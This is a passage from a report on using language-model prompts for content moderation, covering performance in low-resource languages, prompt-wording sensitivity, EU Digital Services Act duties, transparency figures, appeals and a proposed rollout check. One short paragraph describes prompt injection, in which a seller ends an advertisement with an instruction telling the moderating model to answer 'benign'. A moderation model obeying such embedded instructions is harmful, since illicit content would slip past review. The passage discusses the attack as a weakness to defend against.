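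An explanation in the platform's terms is therefore weak evidence that the model applied the platform's rule. A better check is to remove the rule from the prompt and see whether the verdict changes. This check would also help with appeals, since a user can't properly contest a decision if the stated reason played no part in it.

### Languages with little data

A detector that works well in English or Chinese may do much worse in other languages. In *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) had native speakers label tweets in 15 African languages as hateful, abusive or neutral. They compared GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with a smaller model fine-tuned on the labelled tweets. The table gives F1 scores for four of the languages and the reported averages for all 15.

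| Language | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, 20 examples | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tigrinya | 46% | 60% | 78% |
| Hausa | 57% | 58% | 82% |
| Swahili | 74% | 85% | 91% |
| Yorùbá | 75% | 77% | 74% |
| Average of 15 | 63% | 72% | 78% |

Examples helped GPT-4o a lot in Tigrinya but hardly at all in Hausa. Language isn't the only thing that affects the scores, because the way researchers collected the tweets and the mix of labels also varied between languages. Annotators agreed with each other less on the Tigrinya tweets than on the Yorùbá ones, so the Tigrinya task may have been harder.

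Fine-tuning did better on average, but it needs enough labels of the right kind. The Yorùbá set had only 150 hateful tweets, and the fine-tuned model's F1 on that class was 12%, compared with 53% for GPT-4o with 20 examples. But the shortage of labels can't be the whole explanation, because the isiZulu set had just as few hateful tweets and the fine-tuned model still outperformed GPT-4o on it.

General tests of language ability are a poor substitute for testing moderation. OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard models on knowledge questions in 14 languages. At its medium reasoning setting, the larger model scored 58% in Yorùbá, the lowest of any language, compared with an average of 80%. Yet Yorùbá was GPT-4o's best language for detecting hate speech when it was given no examples. The two results come from different models and tasks, and OpenAI notes that its test doesn't directly measure classification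 under a policy.

Little evidence exists on detecting illicit promotion in languages other than Chinese and English. The dataset that Wu and colleagues used for the 13-way task contains only about 780 items in all other languages combined, or 60 per class if they are spread evenly. That is too few to establish how well a detector works in Thai or Arabic, let alone whether a confidence threshold chosen for Chinese posts would be safe in those languages.

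## Who can check the system and challenge its decisions?

A platform that enforces its rules through a prompt can change how it judges millions of posts by editing one sentence. An employee could add a clause banning offers to sit exams for other people, and the model could be applying it to every new post within minutes. If the clause also leads the model to flag tutors' posts by mistake, the platform may not find out until the tutors complain.

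The older method, training a classifier on human labels, was slower partly because people had to apply a rule before a machine did. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators tested a draft policy by inventing borderline cases and reporting what they found unclear. The classifier then learned from thousands of their labels, so one person's misreading had little effect. With a policy prompt, the model applies the rule directly, without learning from a labelled dataset, and a badly worded clause affects every verdict that depends on it.

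Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, show how much the wording of a prompt can affect accuracy. With moderators from a music platform, they labelled 2,115 requests for playlists and had GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, sort them into categories such as hate and self-harm. They then rewrote the policy in several styles with almost the same meaning. The model was most accurate with a version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with a wordy one. They don't measure how many unclear rules the annotation round used to catch.

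Two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, were both about 79% accurate, but they gave different verdicts on some of the same requests. Two versions with 79% accuracy can disagree on as many as 42% of requests, if they never get the same request wrong. A platform that compared only the accuracy scores would conclude that nothing had changed, even though some users would get a different decision.

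### Who is responsible for a prompt?

Policy specialists used to write the rules, and engineers built classifiers from labelled data. Now an engineer who rewrites a clause in the prompt to improve the model's results may also change what the platform bans, and a policy specialist may not foresee how a sentence will affect the model's decisions. Palla and colleagues recommend that the two groups work on prompts together. They also worry that platforms will start to prefer rules that models can apply easily. A ban on any post that mentions taking an exam for someone else is simpler to enforce than one that depends on what the writer is offering, but it would also catch news reports.

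A wrong verdict could come from the policy, the prompt written from it, or the way the model applied that prompt. Different people, sometimes at different companies, are responsible for each. Palla and colleagues also point out that it is unclear which prompt edits a platform should document, since even a change of punctuation can alter verdicts.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) argue in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that prompts alone cannot govern moderation. One reason is that the model's developer can add its own instructions, which take priority over the platform's, so the platform's rule may not have the effect its wording suggests. This also matters to regulators, because policymakers have begun to treat system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model, as a way to control its behaviour (*Prompt Governance?*, 2026).

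Another reason is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in the content it has to judge. A seller could end an advertisement with an instruction to answer "benign". Traditional classifiers can also be fooled, but not this way, because they don't take instructions.

Neumann and colleagues also argue that moderators lose expertise when they stop applying the rules themselves, and that a model cannot take responsibility for a decision. They conclude that models should only assist people. Their short position paper includes no experiments, and the argument about responsibility applies equally to the classifiers that platforms have used for years. A company can be held responsible for a decision whichever kind of software it used. The stronger objection to prompts is that a company can change them so quickly that it may not be able to work out which rule it applied.

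### The case for prompts

A platform can also correct mistakes in a prompt quickly. If a rule against taking exams for other people leads the platform to remove tutors' posts, someone can add an exemption for tutoring and run the removed posts through the model again that day. Correcting a trained classifier usually takes longer because it requires new labels and retraining.

A written rule is also easier to inspect than a classifier's weights. A complaints reviewer can compare the clause with the post and see whether the verdict makes sense, even if the model's explanation is unreliable. Users can do the same only if the platform publishes the clause. Neumann and colleagues note that some moderators may want to keep their prompts secret so people can't work around them.

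Kath and colleagues suggest using models to summarise long video transcripts and comment threads for reviewers and to draft explanations for users. This could reduce how much disturbing material people have to look at. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the writer Charles Arthur as saying that human moderators are traumatised by the work, but that handing it to AI brings complaints about lost jobs and accountability. The benefit is probably smaller for illicit promotion than for violent or sexual content, because many of the advertisements are only a line or two of text.

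### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on how online platforms moderate content. Its adopted text, published by the Council of the European Union, requires platforms to explain their decisions, hear complaints and publish figures on their automated systems, though small companies are exempt from some of these duties. The law doesn't forbid automatic removal.

Article 17 requires a platform to give the user a statement of reasons when it removes a post, reduces a post's visibility or suspends an account. The statement must disclose any use of automated means in the decision. It must also name the law or term of service the platform relied on and explain why the post breaks it.

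Giving a reason for a decision is difficult when the content belongs to an unseen category. A model can label an advertisement offering to sit exams for other people "illicit" when no rule mentions exams, but the platform can't give "illicit" as its reason. It has to cite an existing ground, such as a general ban on facilitating illegal activity. If the trade is legal where the user lives and the terms don't cover it, the platform may have no valid ground, which could easily happen with surrogacy.

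Article 14 requires platforms to set out their restrictions in their public terms and to tell users about significant changes, so adding a clause to the prompt is not enough. The article doesn't define "significant". A platform could reasonably treat exam-sitting as an example of fraud that its terms already ban, but a ban on a previously permitted trade would be a new restriction. For a new restriction, the platform should change its public terms before it changes the prompt, or it will punish sellers under a rule they could not have read.

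Article 17 also has an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which probably covers many illicit advertisements. If the detector mistakes a tutor's post for spam and the post is removed, the tutor might get no explanation. Article 20, on complaints, has no such exception, but people are unlikely to complain about a decision they don't know about.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. The platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff, and not "solely on the basis of automated means". This protection applies only after the penalty and only if the user complains. For a new category, the staff may have no guidance beyond the clause that caused the mistake. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body under Article 21, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

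Article 15 requires platforms to publish indicators of their automated systems' accuracy and possible error rate. It also requires the number of moderation measures by type of violation, but not accuracy by type. A detector could therefore get every exam-sitting post wrong without noticeably changing the published figure. Nobody can calculate an error rate for exam-sitting until people have labelled some posts about it.

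### What the published accuracy figures show

The first reports in a standard EU format came out in early 2026. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) explains that the largest platforms must report twice a year. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the reports of eight platforms for the second half of 2025. These are some of the figures that the platforms gave for their automated moderation:

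| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook's figures could all be correct, because when violations are rare, a system can miss many of them and still have high accuracy. YouTube's figures for user content and advertisements probably don't measure the same thing. Taken literally, they mean that its system found nearly all violations in advertisements but only about one in 670 in user content, a recall of 0.15%.

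The law allows such differences. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) points out that the EU's reporting template has platforms report accuracy, precision and recall, along with the method behind them, but doesn't define accuracy. A platform could count a decision as correct unless someone successfully challenged it. Its reported accuracy would then rise if it rejected more complaints.

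Platforms also disclose automation inconsistently. They must send their statements of reasons to a public EU database, and the eight platforms submitted 630 million for those six months. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although their reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, even though it made them almost instantly. If the notices sent to users contain the same information, many people can't tell whether a person looked at their post.

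### Reviewers and appeals

Platforms are cutting the staff who would catch these mistakes. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* (Israel, 2026) reports that layoffs in Ireland and Spain affect hundreds of workers, and *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) reports that TikTok is replacing moderators with AI. Meta said in June 2026 that AI already did half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). Meta wanted to raise that share above 90% for certain kinds of content by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026).

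In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that some moderation teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff (quoted in Heer). They also complained that the AI systems miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and that users find it harder than before to get a wrong decision corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

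Both accounts could be true, because a system could make fewer mistakes overall and still do worse on unusual cases, including new trades. The employees describe cases they have seen, which can't show how common the mistakes are. Meta reports averages and, like Google in its figure on mistaken suspensions, gives no starting rate.

Automation may also make enforcement less sensitive to local law. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of the EU database, found that automated moderation was associated with faster and more uniform enforcement, while manual moderation was slower but more often specific to a territory. Uniform enforcement suits bans on stolen passwords better than bans on gambling or surrogacy, which are legal in some countries.

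The published staff numbers don't show whether enough reviewers remain. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube listed 6,024 moderators under no particular language and didn't explain what they do. X reported more moderators proficient in English than it had in total. York and McSherry (2026) recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that six years earlier the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called for automated moderation to be highly transparent.

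Appeals often succeed. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested about 165 million decisions with the platforms and won about 30% of the time, according to European Commission figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues. In the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies handled more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

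These aren't error rates for moderation as a whole, because people choose which decisions to challenge. They may be more likely to appeal when the platform is clearly wrong, which would make the rate too high. Some people never appeal. The figures also cover every kind of content, so we can infer little from them about illicit promotion. Sellers can often open a new account more easily than win an appeal, so they have less reason to complain than a tutor with an established account.

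### Using appeals to find a bad rule

Successful appeals can still establish that a rule is working badly. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, treat them as a minimum count of wrongful removals. If D is the number of removals, R the number reversed on appeal, and e the share of those reversals that didn't correct a real mistake, then

share of removals that were wrong ≥ (1 − e) × R / D

Suppose a new exam-sitting rule removes 2,000 posts and the platform reverses 120 of the removals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 6% of the removals were wrong. If a quarter of the reversals were goodwill gestures, the minimum is 4.5%. These minimums hold even if the people who appealed were not typical, because wrongful removals that nobody challenged can only raise the true share.

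The minimum can only rise as more appeals arrive, so a platform can act on it within days. It must count only reversals of decisions made under that rule, and exclude reversals based on new evidence or a later change of policy. A low minimum doesn't show that the error rate is low, since wrongly flagged users may not have appealed. The method is still purely theoretical, and comparing the minimum with an acceptable error rate means little unless the platform sets that rate in advance, which EU law doesn't require.

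### A check for new categories

No published study has tested a complete procedure for adding a new category to a policy prompt. The procedure below combines practices that platforms already use with unevaluated proposals.

The platform would first save a numbered version of everything that affects the verdict: the policy text, any examples, the model and the threshold. It would record who approved each change and why, and attach the version number to every decision. Palla and colleagues propose a similar record, called a "prompt genealogy", but worry that documenting every small edit would be too much work. Software can save the text automatically, so people would only need to write down the reasons. The benefit is untested, although the punctuation experiment is good evidence that small edits can matter.

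The platform would run the prompt on a fixed set of labelled posts before the rule took effect and after every change. Pinterest already requires prompts to reach a minimum score on such a set. The set for exam-sitting might contain 50 real advertisements and 150 harmless posts about tutoring, practice papers and cheating scandals. Two people should label the posts independently, using only the written rule. If they disagree often, the rule is unclear, a problem the annotation round used to reveal.

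A small set can rule out only large problems. If the model wrongly flags none of n harmless posts, the highest false positive rate that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the f for which

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, or f ≈ 3/n

With 150 posts, that is 2%. The platform should also compare versions post by post, because two versions with the same score can make different mistakes. It should hide some of the posts from whoever edits the prompt, so that nobody adjusts the wording to fit the test.

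Once the rule was live, people would check random samples of what the model flagged and what it passed. If 140 of 200 flagged posts really broke the rule, precision would be between about 64% and 76%. The sample of passed posts will probably contain few or no examples of a rare trade, so reports from users and other teams have to fill the gap. Agarwal and colleagues use them to calculate a maximum for recall:

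recall ≤ correct removals / (correct removals + confirmed misses)

With 1,400 correct removals and 600 confirmed misses, recall is at most 70%. The correct removals must include those made by every other system on the platform, or the maximum will be too low. Platforms already use random sampling, but this formula, like the one for appeals, hasn't been tested on real records.

While the category is new, a person would decide before the platform removes a post or suspends an account, because most flags for a rare trade may be wrong. EU law doesn't require this human review, and no study has compared results with and without it. Sending people only the low-confidence verdicts would not be enough, since nobody has measured whether models are less confident about unseen categories.

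Whether a platform can afford this depends on the false positive rate. On a platform with 100 million posts a day, a narrow rule that wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless posts would flag about 10,000 of them daily. At 30 seconds each, checking them would take about ten full-time reviewers. At a false positive rate of 1.2%, it would take about 1,250 reviewers. A platform that couldn't hire that many would have to narrow the rule or review only the most-viewed flagged posts. It could not quietly hide the rest, because Article 17 requires platforms to give reasons for reducing a post's visibility.

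Finally, a provisional rule would expire, perhaps after 90 days, unless the platform renewed it. This is a proposal, and the best period is unknown. Without a deadline, a clause written in a hurry could stay in the prompt for years after the trade has disappeared. Before renewing the rule, the platform would need to review the sampled precision and the appeals, and confirm that its public terms cover the trade. The rule would end early if reversals passed a limit set at the start. The platform would still have to keep a copy of the expired rule, because users have at least six months to complain and a reviewer needs to know which rule the model applied.
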